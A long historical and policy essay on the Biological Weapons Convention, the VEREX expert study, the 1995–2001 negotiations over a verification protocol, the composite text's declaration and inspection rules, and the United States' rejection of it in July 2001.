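# The 2001 anthrax letters and the abandoned verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention

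## The Biological Weapons Convention and why it had no inspections (1969–1994)

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), signed in 1972 and in force since 1975, bans its members from developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring biological and toxin weapons. It has no inspectors. From 1995 to 2001 its members negotiated a protocol, a legally binding supplement that would have added declarations, visits and investigations, but the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. That autumn someone mailed anthrax to American news offices and senators. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, reported that on 7 December, the last day of a conference to review the treaty, the American delegation proposed ending the negotiators' mandate. The members could not agree and suspended the conference for a year. The anthrax attack did not revive the protocol, and some of the reasons date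 from the treaty's creation.

### Nixon's renunciation and the purpose test

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States was unconditionally giving up biological weapons and would confine its biological research to defensive work such as immunisation. The American offensive programme had run since 1943. Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird, found that none of the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed ending it, because they thought the weapons militarily useless next to the nuclear arsenal. They asked to continue defensive germ research, which Nixon's statement allowed. In February 1970 Nixon extended the ban to toxins, the poisons that living organisms produce.

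Britain had proposed in 1968 to deal with biological weapons separately from chemical ones. The Soviet Union at first opposed the split but accepted it in March 1971, and that August the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts. The treaty opened for signature in April 1972, with the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom as depositaries, the governments that handle its formal business.

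Under Article I, a member may never develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins of "types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The same ban covers weapons and equipment designed to deliver them for hostile purposes. The article doesn't list forbidden agents or set quantity limits, so whether a material is allowed depends on what it is for.

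This wording covers agents that nobody had thought of in 1972, which a list could not have done, but it also makes the treaty very hard to check. A laboratory that grows anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine and one that grows them to fill a bomb may own the same strain and the same fermenters, the tanks in which microbes multiply. An inspector who finds the tanks knows what the laboratory could do but still has to work out why it has them. According to the BWC Special Conference's *Summary Record of the 2nd Meeting* (1994), Finland's delegate said that banned work might involve very small quantities in small laboratories, and that a violator could easily destroy many agents before anyone came to look. He thought that advances in science had made these problems easier to solve than they had been twenty years earlier.

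Under Article III of the convention, a member may not transfer biological weapons, or the means to make them, to anyone, or help anyone to get them. Under Article X, members promise each other the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses, and have a right to take part in it. Both articles can apply to the same fermenter, so a government can cite Article III to refuse a sale that the buyer claims a right to under Article X.

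The remaining two articles deal with suspected violations. Article V commits members to consult one another and cooperate when a problem comes up. Article VI lets a member complain to the United Nations Security Council and requires members to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts, but any of the Council's five permanent members, which include all three depositaries, can veto an investigation. States made little use of either article. Cuba called the first formal consultative meeting under Article V in 1997, and Russia lodged the first Article VI complaint in 2022.

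### Why the drafters left inspections out

Brazil's delegate gave the plainest explanation at the same meeting in 1994, saying that states had thought biological weapons less technically feasible and less strategically effective than other weapons of mass destruction, and effective verification too difficult. Verification here means collecting and judging evidence on whether a state keeps its obligations. *The BWC Protocol* (Ward, 2004), a sharply critical history of the later negotiations, describes the treaty as relying instead on self-policing, in which each member watched the others with its own intelligence services and could raise its findings under Article V or Article VI.

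Going without inspections was defensible as long as biological weapons had little military value, because failing to catch a cheat would then do little harm. But that low value was a military judgement. The American chiefs of staff shared it, and nothing in the treaty obliged other governments to agree.

The Soviet offensive programme dated from the 1920s and continued until at least 1992, including the whole time the Soviet Union was a depositary of the treaty. In 1979 anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, near an illicit Soviet biological weapons facility. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that offensive work had gone on there, but Ward recounts that Russian delegates to the protocol negotiations still blamed meat after that. An unexplained outbreak is one of the few signs of a hidden programme that outsiders can see. They saw this one, but the treaty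 offered no way to send anyone to the site except through the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

South Africa also ran a clandestine programme, according to *The Limits of Modest Progress*, an account by Borrie, a former New Zealand arms control negotiator. Iraq's programme caused international alarm during the Gulf War of 1991, and Revill, Borrie and Lennane (2022), in *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?*, see it as having underlined what the treaty lacked. Although the Soviet case had shown that trust alone was not enough, Iraq suggested that inspectors might not be enough either, at least against a government set on misleading them. The Security Council sent inspectors to Iraq after the war, under the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), and Borrie writes that in the early years of the protocol talks Iraqi deception seemed to be holding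 them up successfully. He counts this among the reasons why the United States and Russia were lukewarm about a verification instrument from early on. Another was the mixed success of an attempt by Britain, the United States and Russia to inspect one another's facilities in the early 1990s.

### The yearly information exchange

As a modest first remedy, the members agreed at the 1986 Review Conference to exchange information every year on certain biological activities, and they extended the scheme in 1991. These confidence-building measures included no procedure for checking the information, and the scheme itself imposed no consequences on a state that filed a false report or none at all.

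Few states took part. Speaking for the European Union in 1994, Germany's delegate said that the treaty's members had exchanged little data since 1992. The delegate added that, even with a simplified form, only a few more states had reported than between the 1986 and 1991 conferences. Sweden's delegate said that far too few of the treaty's more than 130 members contributed. Donald Mahley, speaking for the United States, called the measures relatively disappointing.

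All three concluded that the next set of measures had to be legally binding. This was a natural conclusion, but the poor returns do not quite prove it. A government may skip a form because nothing compels it to answer, or because it has nobody to fill in the form, and a binding rule addresses only the first problem. Even a full set of returns would not have exposed the Soviet programme, because no one was responsible for checking them against what was in the laboratories.

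### What the VEREX experts found

Some members wanted to start negotiating a verification agreement at the 1991 Review Conference, but the United States blocked this. According to Ward, it held that verifying the treaty was extraordinarily difficult at best and that an international regime certainly could not do it. As a compromise, it accepted a technical study by a group of government experts, which became known as VEREX. Tibor Tóth, a Hungarian diplomat who later chaired the protocol negotiations, led the group through four sessions in Geneva between March 1992 and September 1993.

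The conference gave the experts a demanding question. They were to look for measures that could determine whether a state was making or keeping agents without a peaceful justification, or weapons to deliver them. They were to judge each measure by six criteria:

- the amount and quality of the information it yields, and what it misses
- whether it can tell banned from permitted activity
- whether it can settle doubts about compliance
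- the technology, staff and equipment it needs
- its financial, legal, safety and organisational implications
- its effect on research, industry and commercial secrets

VEREX's *Report* (1993) contains the list of 21 candidates that the group drew up at its first session and later modified:

| Where | Kind of measure | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Off-site | Information monitoring | Surveillance of publications; surveillance of legislation; data on transfers and production; information sharing among states |
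| Off-site | Data exchange | Declarations; notifications |
| Off-site | Remote sensing | Satellite; aircraft; ground-based surveillance |
| Off-site | Inspections | Sampling and identification; observation; auditing |
| On-site | Exchange visits | International arrangements |
| On-site | Inspections | Interviewing; visual inspection; identification of key equipment; auditing; sampling and identification; medical examination |
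| On-site | Continuous monitoring | By instruments; by personnel |

Every measure had some use, but the experts agreed that no single one was a reliable way to determine whether a state was breaking the treaty. They considered some inherently unable, when used alone, to distinguish banned from permitted work.

The experts then looked at combinations of measures. Testing every possible combination was impractical, so they took five examples, one of which combined declarations, information sharing among states, satellite surveillance and visual inspection. For each example, they asked only whether the measures achieved more together than the sum of what each achieved alone. They left the simple cumulative effect out of the analysis. Some combinations did achieve more, but some weaknesses remained however the experts combined the measures, and in some cases combining them made the weaknesses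 worse. The group stressed that the five examples were not proposals for a regime. Declarations were the measure its rapporteurs most often wanted to pair with others, and inspection was the most common on-site measure in those pairings.

The experts also heard about two trial inspections, one by Canada and the Netherlands at a large vaccine facility and one by Britain at a pharmaceutical pilot plant. All three governments said that the access they gave had not compromised commercial confidentiality. Although two trials reported by the governments that ran them are thin evidence, and VEREX itself said that protecting commercial secrets needed more work, the trials did test the kind of inspection that industry feared.

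The group agreed that some of the measures would help strengthen the treaty, and that the measures could be useful "to varying degrees" in raising confidence, through greater openness, that states were keeping their obligations. It left technical questions open. For instance, many measures would need agreed lists of agents, and these were hard to draw up, as one would expect under a treaty that bans or allows an agent depending on its intended use.

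Ten years later, Ward called the results "vague and inconclusive" and thought the exercise had mainly given supporters of a protocol a way to wait for American policy to change. American officials were more positive at the time. Mahley said in 1994 that the experts had identified measures that would help to distinguish banned from permitted activities and so reduce ambiguity. Both descriptions fit the experts' report, because the experts had answered an easier question than the one they were given. They found ways to learn more about what a state was doing, but no way to determine whether it was cheating.

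American policy had changed by then. According to Ward, the Clinton administration, which took office in 1993, shared its predecessor's doubts about whether anyone could verify the treaty, but decided that a protocol that fell short of verification could still deter violations by making biological activities more open. The European Union's spokesman, however, said that the VEREX results had convinced its members that the treaty could be verified.

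### The mandate of 1994

A majority of members asked for a Special Conference to act on the experts' findings, and 79 states took part when it met in Geneva from 19 to 30 September 1994, according to the BWC Special Conference's *Draft Final Report* (1994). Tóth presided. The European Union wanted mandatory declarations and, above all, short-notice inspections. Mahley, who would announce the American rejection in July 2001, supported a legally binding protocol but opposed amending the treaty itself. He left open whether there should be routine visits to declared facilities, visits only on suspicion, or both. The United States aimed to have a protocol ready for adoption in 1996, according to *Biological Weapons Convention* (1994), a fact sheet on the Federation of American Scientists' site.

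The conference created the Ad Hoc Group, open to all members, to draft proposals. Its mandate, which Dando and Whitby (2024), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination*, quote in part, was cautious about the central point. The group was to consider appropriate measures, "including possible verification measures", for inclusion "as appropriate" in a legally binding instrument. It had four subjects:

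- Measures to promote compliance, including those from the VEREX study. This was what the Western states had come for.
- Confidence-building measures, both the existing ones and improved versions, for inclusion in the new regime.
- Definitions of terms and objective criteria. Russia demanded this part as its price for agreeing to negotiate, by Ward's account.
- Specific measures to put Article X into effect, at the insistence of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing states.

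Revill and colleagues describe the four parts of the mandate as a balanced package. Ward sees the definitions and the Article X part as Trojan horses and traces the failure of 2001 to them. He judges the mandate with hindsight, and he mostly infers Russia's and Iran's motives from their proposals. His procedural point is stronger. The protocol would need consensus, so any state that cared about one part could hold up the rest until it was satisfied.

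The requirements for compliance measures were also hard to reconcile. The measures had to be reliable but no more intrusive than they needed to be to work. Both might be achievable in a treaty that counts warheads, but the BWC's prohibitions depend on purpose, which an inspector gets closer to establishing mostly by seeing more of the records, the staff and the contents of the freezers. The negotiators therefore had to settle how much a state would have to show. Their mandate is formally still in place. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) states that this newer body does not supersede or change it.

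## What the draft protocol would have required, and who opposed which parts (1995–May 2001)

The Ad Hoc Group met in Geneva several times a year from 1995. From the summer of 1997 it worked on a rolling text, in which disputed wording stood in square brackets. About 1,400 brackets remained in April 2001, according to Rissanen's *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining* (2001). Tóth, the chairman, tried to settle the disputes by consulting delegations one at a time and circulating written proposals. By February 2001 these proposals covered more than 85 per cent of the protocol, the Acronym Institute reported. After South Africa, the European Union and others asked to see the full text, he issued a 210-page composite text without brackets on 30 March.

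Most of the wording came from parts of the rolling text that delegations had already agreed. Where they had not agreed, Tóth chose a compromise, telling them he meant to make "all delegations unhappy". Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001) review the text article by article in *The Composite Protocol Text*. They supported the protocol and found nearly every compromise reasonable, so their description of the text is more useful than their verdict on it. Brugger's *Executive Summary of the Chairman's Text* adds much of the practical detail, such as how many inspectors could visit and for how long.

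The protocol would not have banned anything new. Only some of the declared sites would have been open to visits, and investigations would have been reserved for cases where one state accused another.

### What states would have had to declare

Within 180 days of the protocol taking effect, each state would have made two declarations. The first covered any offensive programme between 1 January 1946 and the date the BWC came into force for that state. The second covered its defensive programmes over the ten years before the protocol. The 1946 date was a compromise too. China wanted to go back to 1925, which would have covered Japan's wartime programme, and France preferred to start in 1975.

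After that, by 30 April every year, a state would have declared:

- its biodefence programme, with a summary of the work, and its larger biodefence facilities
- its maximum-containment laboratories, which are built for the most dangerous microbes
- high-containment facilities of more than 100 square metres, if they had made vaccines or certain other products, or had genetically modified an agent on the protocol's list
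- containment facilities for plant diseases, above the same size
- work with listed agents or toxins that involved certain kinds of production, genetic engineering or spraying into the air
- plants producing vaccines, other microorganisms or biological pest-control agents, under specified conditions
- some plants making other microbial products for public sale, about which the state would give only general information

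The list of agents determined who had to fill in a form. It did not define what the treaty banned, and the draft stated that unlisted agents could matter too. Tóth thus kept the purpose test of Article I while giving officials a list they could apply without arguing about anyone's intentions.

Biodefence was the most sensitive item. The United States, which had a large programme, cited national security and wanted to declare only research and development. Others wanted everything declared because the line between defensive and offensive work is thin. Tóth's formula, as Rissanen describes it, covered facilities that studied how microbes cause disease or travel through the air, if they had more than 15 staff or 15 person-years of work. A state with fewer than ten such facilities would have declared the largest ones, making up 80 per cent of the effort. A lower threshold of two people or two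 person-years would have covered smaller programmes. Some delegations feared that this treated large and small programmes unequally, since a three-person laboratory might have to be declared in one country but not in another. Declared biodefence facilities would also have reported how much biological material they held, in ranges such as 10 to 50 grams.

A government that was a year late with its first declarations, or six months late with an annual one, would have lost the right to read other governments' declarations. After longer delays, it could also have lost its vote or its right to sit on the Executive Council, the governing committee of the planned organisation. The older confidence-building measures had no such penalties. The draft also offered expert visits to help governments compile their declarations, which would have benefited states that had skipped the yearly exchange because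 they lacked staff.

### One vaccine plant, from declaration to investigation

Suppose a company makes anthrax vaccine in a country with 40 declared facilities open to random visits. That number is consistent with what several European governments expected, tens of facilities per country.

Each April the government would have filed a form about the plant and its equipment, which every other member in good standing could have read. The form would not have required commercially confidential information, so the company could have kept its production process secret. At this stage an outsider would have known that the plant existed and roughly what it was for, but only on the government's word.

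The organisation's staff could then have made transparency visits to facilities chosen at random, without any accusation. They could have made at most 120 visits of all kinds worldwide each year, of which 60 to 90 would normally have been random. A state with declared facilities would have received at least two random visits every five years and at most seven in any one year. If a state had 40 declared facilities, each would have had a yearly chance of between 1 and 18 per cent of a random visit. No facility would have received more than three random visits in five years.

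The host government would have had 14 days' notice naming the plant. Up to four visitors would have arrived, normally with instant cameras, voice recorders, protective clothing and computers, and the hosts would have operated the cameras. The visitors could have compared the form with what they saw, and a large fermenter missing from the form would have been hard to explain. But the host would have decided how far they could go and which information they could see. If it refused access, the visitors' report could not have mentioned the refusal. Some delegations disliked that rule, and they had a point, because other governments would want to know if a plant repeatedly refused access.

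If a neighbouring government had read in a trade magazine that the plant had a second production line not listed on the form, it could have asked for clarification. The plant's government would have had 30 days to answer in writing, and a meeting would have followed if the answer did not settle the matter. The organisation's director-general could then have suggested that the plant's government invite a visit. If no invitation came within 21 days, the Executive Council could have ordered a clarification visit, by a two-thirds vote if it could not reach consensus. The host would have had seven days' notice and the same rights to limit access as before. A government that used all its time could have delayed the visit by 58 days, plus the time taken by the meeting and the Council's deliberations.

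If the government had never declared the plant and the neighbour believed it should have, the government could have chosen between this procedure and more general consultations. Delegates called this choice the "fork in the road".

Finally, if the neighbour had accused the plant of growing anthrax for weapons, it would have submitted its evidence and asked for a facility investigation, which needed approval from a simple majority of the Council members present and voting. The host would have had at least 12 hours' notice of the team's arrival in the country, and would have had to let the team into the plant within 108 hours of that notice. Up to 25 investigators could have stayed for 84 hours, and they would have started with the least intrusive methods.

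Even then, the host would have made the final decision on access. Under "managed access" rules, it could have covered sensitive equipment, limited the team's time in a room, closed sensitive parts of the building unrelated to the accusation, and refused sampling. In exchange, it would have had to make every reasonable effort to show its compliance some other way. If the company would not let anyone sample the fermenter, for instance, it might have offered its production records. American officials later objected that violators could clean up a plant in the time available.

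Pearson and colleagues did not expect any single visit to catch a violator. They compared the system to a jigsaw puzzle, in which one can be fairly confident of the picture without having all the pieces, as long as the pieces plainly belong together. A cheating government would have had to keep its declarations, its answers to questions and the look of its buildings consistent for years, both with one another and with whatever other governments learned for themselves. This is a good argument about a Soviet-style programme with many sites and a large staff, but it is weaker for a small team in one room, which would leave little evidence to compare.

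### Who could start an investigation, and who could stop one

Field investigations were for places where someone seemed to have used or released a biological agent. How easily they could start depended on what had happened and whose territory it happened on.

| Investigation | Place | Vote of the Executive Council |
|---|---|---|
| Field, alleged use of weapons | Territory of the state asking for it | Goes ahead unless three-quarters vote to stop it |
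| Field, alleged use of weapons | Territory of another state | Goes ahead unless a simple majority votes to stop it |
| Field, suspicious outbreak of disease | Territory of the state asking for it | Goes ahead unless two-thirds vote to stop it |
| Field, suspicious outbreak of disease | Territory of another state | Needs a simple majority in favour |
| Facility | A particular site under suspicion | Needs a simple majority in favour |

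Every vote counted only members present and voting. Delegates called the rule in the first three rows a "red light" and the rule in the last two a "green light". Many Western delegations wanted a red light throughout, while many in the Non-Aligned Movement wanted a green one.

An outbreak like the one at Sverdlovsk in 1979 would have come under the fourth row. With all 51 Council members voting, the accusers would have needed 26 votes. Getting them would have been difficult, but much easier than avoiding a Soviet veto in the Security Council. The draft also did not accept mass media reports alone as evidence. A field team could have had 30 members and stayed for 30 days. For an outbreak among people, it could have covered 1,000 square kilometres, or up to 2,000 if the host agreed.

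The planned Organization for the Prohibition of Biological Weapons would have had about 250 staff, probably in Geneva or The Hague. An annual conference of all members could have suspended a violator's rights or recommended joint action against it. Serious cases could also have gone to the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. A member that abused its right to request investigations could have lost that right.

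### How it compared with the chemical treaty

Much of this design came from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has its own inspectorate in The Hague. Both systems combine declarations, on-site checks of industry and investigations of suspected violations. The chemical inspectors also monitored declared stockpiles and weapons factories until their owners had destroyed them. Under the BWC nobody was supposed to have either, so the biological inspectors would have spent all their time on the harder job of checking dual-use sites, which can serve both peaceful and weapons purposes.

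Britain declared more than 550 plants at over 150 sites under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Pearson and colleagues expected about a tenth as many under the draft protocol. How often chemical inspectors visit a plant depends on how dangerous its chemicals are, whereas the protocol's random visits would have taken no account of the type of facility. The protocol set out in more detail than the chemical treaty what would happen when declarations were late or unclear. It also put fixed limits on the number of visits and the size of teams, while members of the chemical treaty limit inspections through the yearly budget.

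Pearson and colleagues concluded that the protocol's system was comparable to the chemical treaty's. That seems fair for declarations, but the protocol was weaker on investigations of suspect sites. Under Article IX of the chemical treaty, an inspection of a suspect site goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote against it. The composite text required the accusing state to win a majority vote first. Inspectors would also have less to find, because a few kilograms of a biological agent can do as much harm as a far larger quantity of a chemical one.

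Negotiators could have used trial visits to learn how much visits under the protocol would reveal and what they would cost a company. The VEREX experts had heard about two such trials. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* (2001), an editorial in the quarterly of the Harvard Sussex Program, proposed voluntary trials at biodefence and industrial sites, using the composite text as a starting point, to give delegations a "common base of experience". This suggests that delegations still had little such experience at the end of the talks.

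The drug industry worried most that visitors would leave with commercial secrets, and the composite text did much to address this. Tóth gave the host control over access and exempted certain production plants, such as those making drugs and antibiotics but not vaccines, from random visits until at least the first conference to review the protocol. Supporters of the protocol regretted that governments and companies had not worked on it together more closely. However, a dishonest company could also have used each limit that protected an honest company's process.

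### Russia's definitions

Ward was deputy head of the American delegation from 1995 until February 2001, so he left just before the composite text came out. He describes the other blocs' demands in detail and with open hostility.

By his account, Russia proposed in 1995 that the protocol define more than a dozen terms, including "biological weapon", "hostile purposes" and "armed conflict". A Canadian delegate asked whether the Soviet Union had broken the treaty because it did not know what the words meant. Russia also wanted to set threshold quantities of agents, so that a facility would count as complying if it held less than the threshold and come under suspicion if it held more.

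A state could prepare for biological war without exceeding a threshold, because a starter culture small enough to stay under any reasonable limit can grow into a large stock within days. Ward believes Russia wanted thresholds for this reason, to shelter a programme of its own. That motive is his inference, and a government might also want clear numbers so that rivals cannot accuse it at will, but the objection to thresholds does not depend on what Russia intended.

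Russia's proposals on investigations give his suspicion more support. Russia at first wanted only the Security Council to have the power to authorise them, which would have given Russia a veto. Later it proposed a long review procedure that excluded evidence from defectors. It also opposed investigating suspicious outbreaks of disease at all.

Tóth conceded very little to Russia. He defined a biological weapon in the words of Article I and kept the quantities only as ranges that biodefence facilities would report. These ranges would have given other states some information about a programme without making any amount legal.

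### Technology sharing and export controls

The Non-Aligned Movement wanted the protocol to turn Article X, the promise of peaceful exchange, into specific duties. Its members asked for legally required financial help to build laboratories and vaccine plants, and for a Cooperation Committee to oversee assistance. Western governments feared that the committee would become a place to demand more money, but they came to accept it in principle. In 1999 the movement proposed that requests for technical help should take priority over random visits when there were too many requests, so a year with enough requests would have had no random visits.

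Tóth kept the committee, with 57 members from all regions, but reserved at least half of all visits for random ones. Visits to clarify a declaration could not reduce that minimum. Brazil, which had coordinated the talks on cooperation, was satisfied with his solutions.

Export controls were harder to agree on. The Australia Group, an informal group of states that coordinate their controls on chemical and biological goods, had no standing under the BWC, and states such as Iran and China regarded it as a Western club that held back poorer countries. China, India, Iran and Pakistan mainly wrote the plan to replace it. An exporting state would have had to grant a licence if the buyer certified that the goods were for peaceful use. A buyer who was refused could have appealed to a panel of independent experts, whose majority decision would have bound both sides. Members would also have had to abolish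 the existing control groups.

Ward calls this a "proliferator's paradise". His best argument is that an exporter defending a refusal before the panel would have had to show that the buyer was running a weapons programme, and often could have done so only by revealing secret intelligence and how it had got it. Italy's ambassador argued in May 2001 that exporters had every reason to sell, since the trade was worth a great deal of money, and that they could tell a suspicious order from an honest one with acceptable certainty.

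The buyers disputed that. Nine states, including Mexico, Indonesia and the four that wrote the plan, accepted that a government could use its discretion over exports but wanted protection against arbitrary refusals. A buyer who believes a refusal was unfair is not much reassured to hear that the seller is good at judging buyers. Still, an outside panel probably could not have checked the seller's judgement without seeing the evidence behind it.

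Tóth told the delegations that they could have part of what they wanted or nothing. His text required members to have export laws, ensure that dual-use goods went only to peaceful users, and report yearly totals for certain equipment, including some fermenters. It did not create the appeal panel or abolish the Australia Group. It allowed members to consult one another about transfers, but the European Union and Russia thought that even this went too far. Russia sided with the exporters on this issue and worried about their right to decide for themselves.

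### The European Union and the divided Americans

The European Union wanted a verification system close to that of the Chemical Weapons Convention. It asked for broad declarations and for clarification visits that a state could not refuse, including visits to undeclared sites. It also wanted every kind of investigation to go ahead unless the executive council voted to stop it (the "red light" procedure), and it wanted investigators to be able to take samples out of the country. New Zealand, the Netherlands and Norway also wanted random visits to check whether declarations were accurate. In the draft, these visits had the weaker aim of raising confidence that declarations were consistent with what went on at the site.

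Officials in Washington disagreed about whether the chemical treaty could serve as a model. Ward describes two camps, though he does not say which agencies belonged to which. One favoured wide declarations, random checks, strong investigations and a large organisation. The other thought biological weapons were too different from chemical ones. It argued that someone could make enough agent for a devastating attack in a single room, with equipment sold almost everywhere, and that a country could do without a stockpile by taking over a legitimate plant when it wanted weapons. This camp wanted few declarations, a small organisation and strong investigations.

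American policy began close to the second camp and moved slowly towards the first between 1995 and 2000. The United States came to accept declarations by large producers, and random visits that would make facilities more open without confirming what their owners had declared. The Europeans held out for more, hoping that their allies in Washington would eventually win. Ward says that these divisions did great damage, because no arms control negotiation of this kind had succeeded without American leadership. This is hard to reconcile with his main argument, that the 1994 mandate doomed the talks from the start, because it suggests that American leadership could have made a difference.

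### The spring of 2001

Delegates first discussed the composite text in a session from 23 April to 11 May. Ten of the fifteen delegations that discussed it on the opening day supported it as a basis for negotiation, while China, Iran and Pakistan called it useful background. On 2 May ten states from different blocs, including Brazil, South Africa, Norway and New Zealand, issued a joint statement in its favour. By the end of the session about forty countries had supported it.

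On 4 May, China, Cuba, Indonesia, Iran, Libya, Pakistan and Sri Lanka replied. They pointed out that fewer than 30 working days remained and asked the group to "immediately resume substantive negotiations based on the rolling text". That text had 1,400 brackets, and they did not explain how going back to it would save time. India and Mexico, which often sided with them, did not sign.

Ward takes this statement to mean that the chairman's attempt to force a conclusion "had clearly failed", because the group worked by consensus and seven states had refused his text. Ward adds that Russia and China wanted to remove investigations of suspicious outbreaks, and that Pakistan wanted a right to refuse investigations on grounds of national security.

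Rissanen, writing just after the session, tells it differently. Three days after the statement, Iran said that it was ready to discuss Tóth's proposals so long as the rolling text remained as a "safety net". Several of the seven then joined a paper on export controls, and an Italian delegate thanked them for breaking their silence on the composite text. In the last week all sides took part in informal talks on six subjects:

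- definitions
- declarations
- visits
- transfers
- how to start investigations
- how many states, and which, had to ratify before the protocol took effect

Nobody repeated the call to return to the rolling text. The session's report described that text as the "underlying basis" for negotiations, a phrase that satisfied both sides.

The six subjects were still far from settled, however. On the last, Tóth proposed that the protocol enter into force after 65 ratifications, with a minimum from each region. Iran wanted to require ratification by 50 named states with advanced biotechnology, so that its rivals could not stay outside, but any one of the 50 could then have blocked the protocol. China wanted to require ratification by the three depositaries, which would have given the United States, as one of them, the same power. Rissanen reports that on this and most other points delegations mainly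 repeated their earlier positions.

Her account is a better guide to the mood in Geneva than Ward's, because she wrote at the time and he had already left his post. Brugger's *U.S. BWC Protocol Policy Still Unclear With Talks Short on Time* reports a Russian foreign ministry statement of 26 June that agrees with her, calling adoption of the protocol that year "realistic". Governments sometimes say such things when they expect someone else to be blamed for a failure, and Russia risked nothing by sounding optimistic. But the session did not justify Ward's certainty that the talks were already dead. States often hold on to their demands until the last week of a negotiation, and this one had another four weeks to go.

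Other delegations were also waiting for the Americans. The new Bush administration had been reviewing its policy since February, and its delegation said almost nothing in the formal meetings. An official in Geneva told Brugger that countries such as China were reluctant to negotiate the composite text without knowing what the United States would do. Iran's ambassador said his government could not tolerate making concessions only to see someone undo everything at the last stage. On 11 May Mahley finally spoke for the United States. He thanked Tóth for his explanations and said they would be useful in the American review, but that the United States read several provisions differently. The final session was due to open on 23 July.

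## The United States rejects the protocol (July–August 2001)

The policy review that kept the American delegation quiet in the spring began soon after President George W. Bush took office. Rosenberg, who led the Federation of American Scientists' work on biological weapons, described the review in *Allergic Reaction*, written just before the final session. She reported that Mahley had proposed and directed it, and that negotiators in Geneva considered him an opponent of the protocol. She also reported that the reviewers had found 38 substantive problems with the composite text and recommended opposing it, and that Secretary of State Colin Powell had accepted their recommendation. The government had not published the details.

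Newspapers had been predicting a rejection since April. Mahley announced it on 25 July, the third day of the session, after more than 50 of the roughly 55 states taking part had spoken in favour of finishing the protocol. Writing from Geneva that day, Rissanen (2001) reported in *United States Rejects Protocol* that the decision shocked nobody but that its bluntness and scope surprised many. Mahley had rejected the composite text "even with changes", along with the whole approach behind it.

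### What the protocol was supposed to achieve

Washington File, a State Department news service, published the full speech as *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001). Mahley said that the draft would not improve America's ability to verify compliance, would not raise confidence in compliance, would do little to deter a country that wanted biological weapons, and would put national security and business secrets at risk. He said American officials had looked for amendments that would change these conclusions and had found none. According to Washington File's *Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), he told reporters afterwards that having no protocol was better than having this one, though he did not rule out a radically different one.

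The American complaint about verification rested on a standard that the draft could not meet. As Rosenberg explains, American officials call a treaty verifiable only if they can detect a violation with high confidence before it becomes a military threat to the United States. Mahley agreed that nobody knew how to do this for biological weapons, and he told reporters that for the United States the talks had never been about a verification protocol. Yet the United States had joined in a NATO summit statement of April 1999 that called for "effective verification measures" and a G8 statement of July 2000 that promised to conclude the "Verification Protocol". Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001) quote both in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*.

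Confidence and deterrence were the fairer tests, and Mahley had changed his position on both. In September 2000 he had told Congress that more openness about dual-use sites could complicate cheating, and that visits in other countries had real value. The composite text came out between that testimony and his speech, so he could have been reacting to Tóth's compromises. But Rosenberg points out that the United States had asked for several of the provisions that weakened the text. It had demanded the ban on taking samples during visits and the host's control over access, and had diluted the stated purpose of random visits.

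### Too many sites to list

Mahley's first detailed argument was that no list of facilities potentially relevant to the treaty could be complete, accurate and up to date. American officials had estimated that the United States alone had thousands of them, perhaps tens of thousands, and new ones opened and old ones moved or closed all the time. He concluded that any shorter list would be close to a random selection of the places a cheat might use.

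The draft required states to declare the sites that Rosenberg describes as the most useful to someone starting a weapons programme, such as vaccine plants and the larger biodefence laboratories, rather than every relevant site. She adds that American negotiators had limited the declaration of biodefence facilities and, earlier in 2001, had decided to oppose declaring any production plants except those making vaccines. American officials then complained that the text did not cover all the relevant facilities.

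Her reply shows that the United States was partly to blame for the gaps, but the gaps remained. To answer Mahley, Rosenberg cites Douglas MacEachin, a former deputy director for intelligence at the CIA. MacEachin thought that a government secretly making biological weapons would ideally hide the work inside a commercial plant, which has an innocent reason to buy fermenters and growth media. If the government had to declare that plant, it would not risk a visit and would move the work to an undeclared site. There it would have no cover story for its purchases or staff, and other governments might notice. On this view, a declaration is useful even if inspectors never find anything, because it takes away the best hiding place. This argument, too, is weaker for a few scientists working in one room, who would have little need for commercial cover.

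### The odds of a random visit

Inspectors would have visited only a random sample of the declared sites, and Mahley considered the declared sites themselves an almost random sample of the relevant ones. He called this "twice-removed randomness" and said it would deter nobody. He also expected most visits to be in the countries least likely to be cheating, because those countries had most of the world's biological industry. The draft's limit of seven random visits a year to any one country would have reduced this imbalance but not removed it.

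Mahley gave no odds, but an illustration with invented numbers shows the force of his argument. Suppose that the world has 10,000 relevant sites and that inspectors make 100 random visits a year. Suppose also that when they visit a guilty site they have a 10 per cent chance of recognising the violation. The yearly chance that random visits expose a given guilty site is then:

(100 ÷ 10,000) × 10% = 0.1%

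Over ten years the risk adds up to about 1 per cent. This estimate favours the protocol, because it assumes that all 10,000 sites are open to visits. If governments declare only 1,000 of them, each declared site has a 10 per cent chance of a visit and a 1 per cent chance of exposure each year. The other 9,000 get no random visits, so a government that understood the rules would put its weapons work in one of them.

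Supporters of the protocol could accept this arithmetic because they did not expect random visits to catch cheats. Rosenberg writes that the protocol was meant to raise or remove suspicions so that governments would know where to direct their own intelligence services. The editorial *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* describes declarations, visits and investigations as a single system meant to make governments less sure they could hide a weapons programme. Sites for investigation were not chosen at random and could include undeclared ones.

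The illustration can also include investigations prompted by suspicion. Suppose that a defector, a satellite picture or an odd declaration gives other governments a 5 per cent chance each year of suspecting the guilty site and demanding an investigation, and that the investigation has a 30 per cent chance of producing convincing evidence. The yearly chance of exposure by this route is then 1.5 per cent, whether or not the site is declared. That is fifteen times the figure for random visits across all 10,000 sites, and it comes to about 14 per cent over ten years.

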